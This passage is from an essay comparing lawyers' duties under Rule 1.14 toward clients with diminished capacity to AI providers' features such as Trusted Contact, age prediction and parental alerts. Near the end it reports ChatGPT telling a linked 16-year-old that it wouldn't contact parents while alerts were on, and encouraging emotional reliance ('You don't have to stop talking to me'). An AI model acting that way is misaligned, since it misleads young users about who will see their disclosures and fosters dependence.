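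A month earlier, if the son had not yet gone to court and seemed likely to help his father block the payments, the lawyer could perhaps have told the son about the swindler under paragraph (c). Once the son files his petition, Mr. Jones needs someone to argue his side, and the court has appointed this lawyer to do it.

Staying silent can harm the client, as Sabatino's 2025 slides show in a later episode of Ms. M's story. Her daughter has petitioned for guardianship, and Ms. M opposes it. Shortly before the hearing, Ms. M tells her court-appointed lawyer that she has won $2 million in a lottery and has just paid $10,000 for taxes and fees. The lawyer quickly confirms that it's a scam, but Ms. M insists that it's real. If the lawyer says nothing to the court, Ms. M may keep control of her money and pay the thieves again.

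Besides staying silent or disclosing against her wishes, the lawyer can explain to Ms. M how the scam works and ask her permission to call the bank. The lawyer can also suggest that she offer the court a limit on large payments as an alternative to guardianship. She may accept because this would help her keep her independence, and the lawyer would then be disclosing with her consent. If she refuses, some danger remains, but the daughter and any guardian ad litem can still investigate, while the lawyer may be the only person in the courtroom arguing for what Ms. M wants.

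If Mr. Jones had confided in an AI assistant instead of a lawyer, his son might ask the provider for the chats. Even if the son sounded worried, he would be asking for evidence to use against his father, and the provider should refuse unless Mr. Jones consents or the law requires it to hand them over.

### How Trusted Contact works

A lawyer can meet a client's son and form some opinion of him, but an AI provider usually doesn't know who a user's relatives are. OpenAI addresses this by letting adult users choose in advance who would receive an alert. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this optional feature, which followed a similar system of alerts to parents, on 7 May 2026.

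The user names one adult as a trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings, gives that person's email address and ticks a consent box. The invited person must accept within a week, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* explains that they can leave the role later. Under paragraph (c), by contrast, the lawyer picks the recipient, who may not want to be involved. With ChatGPT, the user's choice largely replaces the check that Comment 18 requires.

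Automated systems then look for conversations about suicide or self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern. The feature is much narrower than Rule 1.14, which covers financial and other substantial harm. Even if Doreen named her son as her contact, he would not get an alert about the $62,000 she wants to send to Martin.

When the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to reach out to that person themselves, and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI won't send the conversation to human review or notify the contact unless the user has received this warning. This is stricter than Comment 17, which lets a lawyer report a protective step after taking it. If a user reads the warning and phones her sister, the sister hears the news in the user's own words, which is better than an automated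 alert. But a user who wants nobody to intervene may stop writing to ChatGPT after seeing the warning.

OpenAI's published steps don't include a second message confirming that an alert was sent. Comment 17 would require a lawyer to tell the client what the lawyer did. A user who knows only that OpenAI *may* have written to her sister might spend the evening wondering what her sister knows. A short confirmation would fix this.

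A small team of trained reviewers reads the flagged conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The reviewers' judgment is the closest equivalent to a lawyer's reasonable belief, but they don't know the user and don't have to decide whether she can make her own decisions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, writes that companies that want fewer false alarms increasingly combine machine detection with human judgment. An hour could be too long for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still directs people to crisis lines.

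If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, by text message or in the app. In its sample notice, OpenAI names the user, says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. OpenAI also says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. The notice includes no part of the chat.

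Leaving out the transcript is close to the limit in paragraph (c), because a sister can check on someone without reading what that person wrote. But it protects less privacy than it might seem to, because for many people the secret is that they have talked about suicide at all. A milder notice might say only that the user could use a call today, though the sister might then wait until the weekend.

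OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* suggests several ways to ask someone to take on the role. One is to tell them that they might get a message "saying I might be having a hard time". The sample notice is much more explicit, so a user who relied on the suggested wording could be surprised by what her contact learns.

### Consent given in advance

Trusted Contact is more like a durable power of attorney than like protective action against a person's will. In both, someone chooses a helper while she is able to, and her choice still counts if her judgment later fails. She can also cancel either one. But a trusted contact only receives a message, while an agent under a power of attorney may be able to sell her house.

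Under the lawyers' rules, the alert would rely on consent under Rule 1.6(a). It would often fail the other two tests. The reviewers need only find that a conversation *may* indicate a serious concern, which is well short of reasonably certain death. Rule 1.14 would also require a finding about the user's ability to decide, which the reviewers don't make. Without consent, a provider would need stronger grounds before telling a relative the same thing.

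Some evidence suggests that people at risk want such an arrangement. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups this year with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), they wanted to be able to name a trusted person while they were thinking clearly. The participants already attended peer support groups, so they may be more comfortable with human help than most people are.

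The consent still has to be informed. A lawyer must explain the material risks of a proposal and the reasonable alternatives before relying on a client's agreement. A ticked box is weak evidence that the user knows that a reviewer may read her chat and that the notice will mention suicide. OpenAI's help pages explain both points, but the settings screen is a better place for them and for the sample notice.

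Consent can also go out of date. A woman might name her husband as her contact and leave him a few months later. A lawyer handling her separation would probably ask whether he should still hold her power of attorney. A provider won't know about the separation unless she mentions it, so it could ask every few months whether her contact is still the right person.

### Users who name nobody

Advance consent doesn't help people who have never heard of the feature. In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users found that they had never received a notice about it in the app. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice.

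OpenAI also told NPR that it had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. Even fairly wide adoption would leave most people in crisis without a contact. If 5% of users had one, and people in danger were as likely as anyone else to have one, the feature would cover about 60,000 of the 1.2 million people a week whose chats show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The people in most danger may be less likely to name someone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. She doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome this belief, or can help them choose someone as well as a trained professional can.

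Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, thinks OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. That seems right, and it would be easy to do. ChatGPT could ask a new user to name a contact when she opens her account, much as a doctor's office asks a patient for an emergency contact, and let her skip the question. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone is in distress, but that is late because the feature stays inactive until the other person accepts the invitation, which could take days.

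If a user in crisis has not named a contact, the assistant can ask who she would want to tell and help her write to that person, so she decides who reads the message and what it includes. A provider that searched her chats for a relative's name would not know whether that relative was safe to contact.

### Contacts who are dangerous

OpenAI advises users to choose someone they know well and trust to respond with care. Some will choose badly, and others may have a controlling partner who demands to be the contact. A notice that the user has been discussing suicide could then help the partner persuade her friends that she is unstable, or help him win custody of their children.

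OpenAI's published steps don't include checking that the contact is safe. Comment 18 would require this check, and the reviewers are well placed to make it because they are already reading the conversation. If a user has written that she is afraid of her husband, and he is her contact, the reviewers should not alert him. Leaving aside a report to the police, the assistant can still offer her a crisis line or a domestic violence service.

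Removing a dangerous contact can be risky because OpenAI sends the removed person a short notification. This is courteous when friends have grown apart, but it could provoke a violent partner. Each account has only one contact, so a user who wants to switch to her sister cannot add her while the partner is still listed. OpenAI could let users turn off alerts without notifying the contact or removing the contact's name.

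### Users who stop confiding

Lawyers keep confidences partly because clients who fear exposure leave out facts their lawyers need. A similar fear could make Trusted Contact less useful. After one warning, a user has some idea of which remarks lead to an alert, and she may avoid them or make them only to an assistant that never contacts anyone. A mistaken alert would give her another reason to do so.

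OpenAI has published no known figures on how users behave after a warning. It could fairly easily count how many people remove their contact or stop using ChatGPT in the following month, and compare them with similar users who have no contact. The feature is optional, so the people most likely to feel watched have at least agreed to it and can opt out. A user who removes her contact but keeps talking to ChatGPT can still get help from it, so it should not respond to the removal by questioning her or pressing her to name someone else.

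## When the person objects to being protected

Paragraph (b) doesn't mention objections, so a lawyer may take protective action over a client's refusal if the client meets all three conditions. The client's wishes mainly affect which measure the lawyer chooses. But if someone has asked a court to appoint a guardian and the client opposes it, the Comments require the lawyer to take the client's side.

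### A client who doesn't know whether she is married

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1296* (2026), issued in July, responds to a New York lawyer's question about a hard case of this kind. A court had appointed the lawyer to represent a woman with Alzheimer's disease, whose sibling wanted a guardian for her. She had recently married and then transferred authority over her finances and medical care from the sibling to her spouse and one other person. Her spouse asked another firm to represent her, but it declined because it seriously doubted that she had the capacity to hire anyone.

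A client told the court's evaluator that she didn't know whether she was married. She couldn't give basic facts about her spouse or her assets, and she was unaware that real estate had recently moved in and out of her trust. Her lawyer concluded that she needed a guardian for her personal care and her property. But she was clear that she did not want a guardian and that she wanted the lawyer to hire an Alzheimer's expert to show that she could manage her own affairs.

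New York still has the older wording of Rule 1.14, which names seeking a guardian as a possible protective action. The committee acknowledged that the lawyer believed the woman met all three conditions, and that the text therefore seemed to permit seeking a guardian. The committee still concluded that the lawyer may not advocate for a guardian and must oppose the appointment.

One reason was that the client sets the objectives in an ordinary lawyer-client relationship. No court had found this woman incapacitated, so the law presumed her competent, and her objective was to remain without a guardian.

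The other main reason was that the court case was already a way of protecting her. Under a New York Comment, a lawyer may seek a guardian over a client's objection only if no other practical way of protecting the client is readily available. Here, the evaluator must interview her, look into her condition and report to the judge. The judge can find her incapacitated only if she can't look after herself or her property and doesn't adequately understand that she can't. The judge can discover that she is incapacitated without her lawyer's help, but if her lawyer wrongly sides with the sibling, there may be nobody left in the courtroom to argue her case.

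The committee also relied on the ABA's new Comment 16, although New York has not adopted it. The comment bars a lawyer from advocating, over the client's objection, for a guardian or any other limit on her legal capacity that someone else has asked a court to impose. A lawyer for the person facing guardianship must argue for that person's objectives if the lawyer knows them or can learn them.

The lawyer can do this without telling the judge that the woman remembers her spouse. The lawyer can make the sibling prove the case, call the expert she asked for, and warn her privately that she will probably lose. If she agrees, the lawyer can also propose something less restrictive than a full guardianship.

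### Why a weak case needs an advocate

O'Sullivan (2002), in *Role of the Attorney for the Alleged Incapacitated Person*, argues that a lawyer should make the client's best case even if the only evidence of her ability is her own opinion. Otherwise the lawyer has in effect decided the case before the judge hears it. One of her examples is *In re Lee*, a Maryland case in which a man's court-appointed lawyer recommended that the court find him disabled and make his daughter his guardian, against his wishes. The lawyer also tried to waive his right to attend the hearing, and objected when witnesses were asked how disabled he was. An appeals court said the lawyer had become virtually the principal witness against the man.

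Judges may not make up for a lawyer like this. *How #FreeBritney Exposes the Need to Disable the Model Rules* (Swadley, 2024) cites findings from the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, that courts grant 94% of guardianship petitions and that a quarter of hearings last less than five minutes. Only about a third of the people facing guardianship have a lawyer. Many of those petitions may be justified, but a judge is unlikely to identify the unjustified ones in five minutes.

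Before New York adopted Rule 1.14, its committee took the different view that a lawyer could petition for a guardian for an incapacitated client even against the client's wishes. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 746* (2001) said that a lawyer who also held a client's power of attorney could petition without the client's consent only if the client was incapacitated, no practical alternative would protect the client's best interests, and nobody else was available to petition.

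That last condition makes the old and new opinions easier to reconcile. The 2001 opinion concerned a lawyer who might be the only person able to bring the danger to a court, while in the 2026 opinion the sibling had already done so. The new opinion's conclusion applies only to proceedings that have begun, and ABA Comment 15 still lets a lawyer consider guardianship when nobody has petitioned and the client needs it.

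### M.R.'s wish to live with her father

The New York committee also quoted *In re M.R.*, a 1994 decision of the New Jersey Supreme Court. M.R. was a 21-year-old woman with Down's syndrome who had lived with her mother since her parents' divorce. As she approached 18, she said she wanted to live with her father, and her mother asked a court for guardianship. Her parents agreed that M.R. could not manage her affairs in general, but disagreed about whether she could decide where to live.

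A court-appointed psychologist testified that the client could decide where to live. Her teacher doubted that she could make "logical adult choices", and a school psychologist put her practical judgment at a six-year-old's level. Her lawyer first reported that she was competent and that her choice deserved considerable weight. After the trial judge interviewed her and summarized her reasons as "boys, babies, and boyfriends", the lawyer said that her choice deserved less weight than he had thought and that either home would suit her. The judge left her with her mother.

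The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Justice Pollock wrote that a person who is generally incompetent may still be able to decide where to live, and that M.R.'s mother had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that M.R. could not. The lawyer's job was to advocate M.R.'s decision, whatever he thought of her competence. A lawyer who instead pursues a client's best interests has no well-defined standard, and may have to judge the client's mental capacity without being qualified to do so.

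The court made an exception for decisions that are "patently absurd or that pose an undue risk of harm", but it didn't define either phrase. M.R.'s choice seems to fit neither. She may have had naive reasons for preferring her father's home, but the trial judge had found that both homes would be loving, and she could move back if she was unhappy. A plan to sleep in a parked car through January would fit the exception better.

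A lawyer could easily stretch the second phrase too far. Anyone who thinks a client needs a guardian presumably also thinks she is at risk without one, so the exception could excuse lawyers from opposing guardianship when their clients most need an advocate. The New York committee quoted the exception but still told the lawyer to oppose the guardian. Comment 16 has no such exception, which makes it a safer rule for guardianship hearings, where a judge will consider the danger anyway.

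Pollock also allowed a worried lawyer to tell the court that it might need a guardian ad litem when a client's preference conflicts with her interests. The guardian can then argue for the client's safety while the lawyer argues for what she wants. Comment 10 of the ABA's 2026 text warns against one lawyer doing both jobs, since they may require opposite arguments.

A drawback of this solution is that a judge who receives such a request learns that the client's own lawyer is worried about her. The client should at least know about the request. In a 2020 case, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a lawyer had asked for a guardian ad litem in good faith, but held that the lawyer should have sent the client a copy of the request.

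Some clients can't express a preference that their lawyer could argue for. A 2021 decision published by the New Jersey Courts concerned M.F., a psychiatric patient too ill to say whether he wanted to remain committed. His legal guardian and his assigned lawyer sharply disagreed. The court let the guardian present his own view of M.F.'s welfare but did not let him take over the lawyer's role.

### Criminal defendants

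A lawyer defending a criminal case may be the first person to notice that the client can't follow what is happening. The new Comment 8 says the lawyer's duties may require seeking a mental health evaluation to find out whether the client can decide how to plead or take a meaningful part in preparing for trial. It doesn't settle what to do if the client refuses. Courts disagree about whether a lawyer may, or even must, raise doubts about a client's capacity without the client's informed consent, and the Comment tells lawyers to look up the decisions in their own jurisdiction.

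Both answers can harm the client. Suppose police arrest a man for stealing a coat, and he would probably serve ten days if he pleaded guilty. He tells his lawyer that the judge is his late father. He doesn't want an evaluation, which might keep him locked up for longer than the sentence. But if the lawyer stays silent, the man may plead guilty without understanding that he is giving up a trial. The guardianship argument doesn't fully apply here, because it's possible that nobody else has raised the question. The judge might notice the man's confusion, but could miss it if the man says little.

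Swadley discusses a related conflict in the case of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose lawyers wanted to use evidence of mental illness to save him from the death penalty. He would rather risk execution than have a court treat him as mentally ill. His lawyers overrode him, and the judge refused to let him represent himself. Swadley thinks the lawyers probably complied with the older version of Rule 1.14 but should have respected his choice, since he was highly intelligent and understood the defenses available to him.

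That is a strong argument if Kaczynski really did understand, because a competent defendant may care more about how he is remembered than about how long he lives. It is weaker if his horror of psychiatry was itself a symptom. Pollock thought courts should be most protective when a bad decision would be hard to reverse, and an execution can't be reversed. But that concern doesn't show which values Kaczynski ought to have had.

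### Does the rule invite bias?

Some critics think that no one should have the power to override clients, or that lawyers should not be the ones to hold it. Harp (2021), in *The Dangers of ABA Model Rule 1.14*, argues that the factors for judging capacity are so vague that a lawyer's stereotypes about old age or mental illness can decide the result. Lawyers make this judgment alone and usually without relevant training. Harp wants objective criteria and, where possible, confirmation by a mental health professional, perhaps through a free ethics committee attached to a bar association.

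A second opinion might well have stopped Eugster, since Mrs. Stead's doctor thought her competent. But getting one means telling another person about the client's difficulties, and doctors have prejudices too. Harp's proposal would work best as an extra check on drastic steps such as seeking a guardian. If a second opinion were required before a lawyer could ask a client to wait a week, the client's loss of privacy would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

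Swadley objects more fundamentally that the rule lets lawyers override disabled people's decisions when other clients may make similar ones, such as gambling away their savings or rejecting a generous settlement. She cites research in which assessors often could not tell incapacity from lack of wisdom. Her replacement rule would require lawyers to have the same relationship with every client, whatever their mental capacity. A client who needed help would sign a supported decision-making agreement with the lawyer, who could explain the dangers but would have to leave the final decision to the client.

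Both critics were writing about the older text, and Swadley sometimes reads its "may" as "must". The 2026 version addresses some of their objections by making support part of the definition and requiring advocacy in guardianship hearings, but it keeps the unequal treatment. The Center for Public Representation, which backed the amendments, still called the wider power to disclose these clients' secrets a "paternalistic double standard".

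Equal treatment would also harm some clients. Under Swadley's rule, Ms. M's lawyer could repeatedly explain that her son was draining her account, but could not report him if she objected, even if she forgot the explanation by the next morning. Swadley replies that people should be free to make serious mistakes, and that lawyers often see undue influence where there is none. This is a good reply when a client understands and accepts the loss, but a weak one when she can't remember the loss long enough to accept it.

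The opposing view, as O'Sullivan describes it, is that the lawyer should work out what is best for the client and recommend that to the court. State laws have reflected both views. O'Sullivan reported in 2002 that North Dakota gave court-appointed lawyers the powers of a guardian ad litem, while Washington forbade them to substitute their own judgment for the client's. Supporters of the best-interests role are right that winning a case can leave a confused person alone with a thief, but in a guardianship hearing a separate investigator can present that danger while the client's only advocate keeps arguing for what the client wants.

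### Between obeying and overriding

Swadley takes one example from a 2011 article by Henry Dlugacz and Christopher Wimmer. Ms. X, a 68-year-old diagnosed with schizophrenia, stopped taking her medication after severe reactions to it. Her apartment is run-down and full of hoarded belongings, and her power is often cut off because she doesn't pay the bills. She has hired a lawyer to oppose a guardianship. Dlugacz and Wimmer would let a lawyer intervene when a client's capacity is limited, but only briefly and to preserve the client's long-term independence. They think the lawyer should keep doubting whether the client needs the intervention.

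David Luban's *Paternalism and the Legal Profession* (1981) offers a way to decide which of Ms. X's wishes deserve the most protection. Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, distinguishes a person's passing wants from the values she identifies with, and both from her interests, such as health, money and freedom, which are useful for almost any goal. To protect a client's interests, he would sometimes let a lawyer override her wants, but not her values. If Ms. X has valued living alone all her life, her lawyer shouldn't sacrifice that for a tidier apartment. If she ignores the electricity bill only because opening envelopes bores her, arranging for someone to pay it is easier to defend.

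Luban's test is difficult to apply because the lawyer has to decide which wishes count as values. A lawyer who loves order may see a crowded apartment as a symptom, when Ms. X likes having her things around her. The test therefore works only if the lawyer asks Ms. X what the apartment means to her, and it can't remove the bias that worries Harp.

Paul Tremblay's *On Persuasion and Paternalism* (1987) puts more weight on persuasion. Tremblay, a law professor, would have lawyers seek guardians for their own clients only in extreme cases. He would let a lawyer press advice harder on a client whose judgment is doubtful, but act without the client's agreement mainly in emergencies. Ms. X's lawyer could visit her several times to argue for automatic bill payments, which might also help Ms. X win her case.

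Persuasion leaves the decision with the person, at least formally, but it can become pressure when she depends on whoever is persuading her. An AI assistant needs a firmer limit on persuasion than a lawyer does because neither fatigue nor billable hours limit how often it can repeat itself, and forty reminders in one evening would wear down many competent people. It should state a serious concern clearly, check that the user has understood it, and raise it again only if something changes or the user seems to have forgotten.

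### Helping a user fight a guardianship

Imagine that Harold, who is 78, asks an assistant to help him stop his daughter from becoming his guardian. In her petition, she says that he has flooded his bathroom twice and owes two years of property tax. The assistant should help him. It shouldn't treat her claim that he is incapable as settled, because the court has yet to decide it.

The assistant can explain the petition to him in plain language, find the hearing date in the papers, and help him ask the court for a lawyer and write down what he wants to tell the judge. It should also tell him candidly that the judge will probably ask about the tax, and that a payment plan and a leak alarm would be more persuasive than denying everything. If he asks it to forge a tax receipt, it should refuse, as it would for anyone.

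Even basic legal information can matter a great deal. Britney Spears told a court in 2021 that she hadn't known she could ask it to end her conservatorship. *Legal Leaders Take Historic Step To Protect Americans Under Guardianship, Conservatorship* (Kohn, 2026) presents the ABA's new rule as a way to prevent such failures by lawyers. An assistant can give this information to anyone who asks, including people who already have a guardian. A provider that withheld legal help from users who seemed confused would deny it to many of the people who face guardianship petitions.

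Harold's daughter may use the same assistant to prepare her side. A lawyer who helped them both would have a conflict of interest. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 986* (2013) found such a conflict where a lawyer representing an incapacitated client in a benefits case also wanted to represent his sister, who sought a guardianship that conflicted with his wishes about where to live. A provider can hardly avoid serving both sides of a family dispute, but it can keep their conversations separate. If Harold and his daughter share a tablet and an account, the assistant should warn him that she may be able to read his plans.

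### When someone else is already protecting the user

The New York committee's argument about existing protection also applies to assistants. While an evaluator is investigating Harold's memory and finances, his provider has little reason to alert anyone else, because that would expose him just to start an inquiry that is already under way.

This argument works only if the other protector knows about the particular danger, can act in time, and is accountable to someone. The evaluator answers to a judge, but a nephew who has taken Harold's bank card and says he is "handling things" may have no one overseeing him and could himself be the danger.

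O'Sullivan writes that a lawyer in a guardianship case need not take other protective action, because someone has already petitioned. This is persuasive for guardianship itself, but it would be too broad if it covered every danger that arises before the hearing. Suppose the evaluator's report is due in three weeks, and Harold writes that a man from his bank is on the phone, waiting for a security code. The assistant should tell him at once to hang up and call the number on his card, and it should not help him send the code.

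### Alone and in immediate danger

In a harder case, an assistant has spent two weeks helping a woman prepare to contest her brother's guardianship petition. Late on Sunday night she writes that she has seriously hurt herself and is alone. She doesn't want an ambulance, because her brother would use it against her in court. A friend has offered to come over, and she asks the assistant for a cheerful message to put the friend off.

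She has a right to help with the petition, but that right doesn't extend to this message. Her lawyer can argue for an unwise outcome because a judge will consider the argument and may reject it. The message to her friend would take effect as soon as she sent it, without a judge reviewing it. The message also fits Pollock's exception for undue risk much better than M.R.'s choice of home did. The assistant should decline to write it, tell her why, and urge her to call emergency services now and let the friend come.

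The court case doesn't protect her tonight either, because the judge and the evaluator don't know she is hurt and couldn't reach her in time if they did. The usual reason for leaving her protection to them therefore doesn't apply. Her objection also carries less weight here under the rules for lawyers, since Rule 1.6(b)(1) would let a lawyer tell someone who could save her life, without first deciding whether she was competent.

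Her objection should still affect how people help her. She may be right about her brother, so a provider that could summon help should contact emergency responders rather than him, and tell them only what they need to find and treat her. The assistant can't know whether what happened that night will stay out of the court case, so it shouldn't promise that it will. It can offer to help her explain the events to her lawyer.

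Once she is safe, the emergency no longer justifies overriding her. If she comes back on Wednesday to finish her answer to the petition, the assistant should help.

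## Users who are minors

Under the 2026 text of Rule 1.14, a child is a client, and her age matters only as far as it affects her ability to make the decision at hand. The rule doesn't let an adult make a ten-year-old's decisions just because she usually can't sign a binding contract or sue anyone on her own.

### Children as clients

The 2026 definition doesn't mention age, so the guidance on children is in Comment 9. Under it, a minor "may have" decision-making limitations because of age and stage of development. The lawyer should still maintain an ordinary relationship with the minor as far as reasonably possible, and should ordinarily argue for what the minor wants if the minor can give direction.

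Suppose Tessa, who is 12 and lives with foster parents, wants to move in with her grandmother. Her lawyer should consider her developmental stage, cognitive and emotional development, ability to communicate and to understand consequences, and the consistency of her decisions. The lawyer should also consider the informed opinions of people who know her and the five factors in Comment 13. If she has asked for this at four meetings and knows she would have to change schools, she can probably direct her lawyer. If she asks only on days when her foster parents have taken away her phone, the lawyer needs to find out more.

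Most children would do badly on the capacity factors if the lawyer compared them with adults, so it is better to compare a child's abilities with what the decision requires. A child may know very well what living with her grandmother is like, yet not understand the choice between a lump sum and monthly payments in an injury claim.

According to an older comment, which the State Bar of Michigan proposes to delete, the law gives weight to the opinions of children as young as five or six in custody cases. The new Comments set no ages, though Comment 2's point about clients' preferences and values covers even very young children.

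Tessa's lawyer would have conflicting duties if a court also made the lawyer her guardian ad litem, who argues for her best interests. If Tessa confides that her grandmother drinks, her lawyer would ordinarily keep the secret and argue for the move, while a guardian ad litem would want the judge to know. Comment 10 calls this position potentially "ethically untenable". The NYSBA Committee on Standards of Attorney Conduct wanted to replace that phrase with advice to consider giving up one of the two roles, but the ABA kept the phrase and added the advice.

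### New York's two exceptions

New York has a separate rule for lawyers whom courts appoint to represent children in family cases. Under Rule 7.2, printed in the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 7. Law Guardians*, a lawyer should follow the wishes of a child who is capable of "knowing, voluntary and considered judgment", even if the lawyer thinks the child is choosing badly. The lawyer may argue against those wishes only if convinced that the child lacks that capacity, or that following the wishes is likely to create a substantial risk of imminent, serious harm.

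The second exception goes further than Rule 1.14. Suppose a 15-year-old wants to go home tonight to a stepfather who has threatened to kill her. She understands the threat but doesn't want to leave her little brother alone with him. She has no decision-making limitations, so paragraph (b) of Rule 1.14 doesn't apply to her, but Rule 7.2 lets her lawyer oppose the return. New York therefore permits some hard paternalism toward children in family court, though not when a child is accused of delinquency, where the lawyer must defend the child zealously.

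Metsch-Ampel, who directs Lawyers For Children, writes in *Discussion of NYS Rule of the Chief Judge § 7.2* that lawyers often confuse a child's bad choice with an inability to choose. Metsch-Ampel stresses that both of the rule's exceptions are narrow and optional. A lawyer who uses one must still tell the court what the child wants, if the child wishes, so the judge can hear both the lawyer's position and the child's.

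The New York committee worried that the ABA's July 2025 draft would make this practice unethical. Under the draft, a lawyer for a minor who could give direction "should advocate" for the minor's objectives, without exception. The committee asked for a clause deferring to local law, but the ABA added the word "ordinarily" instead.

That probably solves most of the problem. The first exception hardly conflicts with Comment 9, under which lawyers should follow a minor's direction only if the minor is able to give it. The second conflicts with the draft because it covers children who are able to give direction. The word "ordinarily" allows for that exception, but a lawyer in a state without a rule like New York's would have to guess which cases aren't ordinary.

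### Guessing a user's age

A child's lawyer knows how old the client is, but an AI provider often has only the birth date the user typed in, and a 13-year-old can easily type a false one.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that ChatGPT would start estimating which accounts belonged to minors. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. ChatGPT automatically applies teen protections to accounts that seem to belong to minors. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age by submitting a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes the submission within seven days.

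OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm someone's age. Lawyers, by contrast, presume that adults have capacity, but OpenAI's default is reasonable for mild protections. An adult mistaken for a minor loses little if ChatGPT declines a violent role-play, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that correcting the mistake means handing over more personal information.

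The system also misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder, so at that error rate some 12 million would get adult settings. The 12% figure predates the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since.

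*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a later test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote like young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning middle school and locker combinations and sometimes stating that they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that considers the age of an account, but ChatGPT's replies correctly gave the user's age as 13 while the adult settings stayed on. When a user plainly states that they are a minor, the provider should apply the teen protections, at least until the user verifies their age.

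### What teenagers get

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It is also supposed to avoid romantic language and emotional dependence. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Other providers have different rules for minors. As of late 2025, Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude's consumer app. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, stopped allowing minors to have open-ended chats in November 2025. Google made one version of its Gemini assistant for children under 13 and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both high risk and found that they seemed to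 be the adult product with extra safety features.

ChatGPT for Teens has a similar weakness. The Youth AI Safety Institute found no meaningful difference between its answers to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. Yet 13- and 14-year-olds are significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to Common Sense research reported by the radio station KPUG 1170. Comment 11 suggests that lawyers use interviewing and counseling skills suited to a child's development. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, ChatGPT's answers to matched mental health prompts became shorter, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

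The institute's psychiatrists had judged that 201 of these prompts warranted a referral for help. After the launch, ChatGPT urged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of its answers to these, up from 87%, but named a crisis line in only 23%, down from 33%. Almost all the earlier answers contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% of the later ones did. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes. An assistant that doesn't ask questions is unlikely to learn whether a child is in immediate danger or which adults are safe.

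### Adam Raine

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT influenced his suicide that April, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied in court causing his death, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

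These are the two sides' claims, not findings by a court. Both could be true, because an assistant can recommend help a hundred times while nobody able to help finds out about the danger.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then receive an alert if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating. A parent may also receive one if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert includes the type of concern but none of the conversation.

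OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. According to its announcement of the controls, OpenAI was also working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

A New York lawyer owes a child "undivided loyalty" and must keep the child's confidences, according to NYSBA standards. Parental alerts give the provider a second loyalty, much as being appointed guardian ad litem does for a lawyer. That can be justified, but the teenager needs to know about it. The adult Trusted Contact feature warns users before any alert, while OpenAI's page on parental controls mentions no such warning. A lawyer who promised not to contact a client's parents and then called them would be deceiving the client. In one test on a 16-year-old's linked account, ChatGPT said it wouldn't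 contact the user's parents, although alerts were on.

Parents may not be able to rely on the alerts either. The Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These lasted from under five minutes to an hour and triggered no alerts. Tests that ran for weeks triggered four. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after it, while the other two came within an hour of testing on the topic.

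The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. That could explain much of the result, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks. But the institute found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. It doesn't say how many, so the test shows that alerts can fail, but not how often or why.

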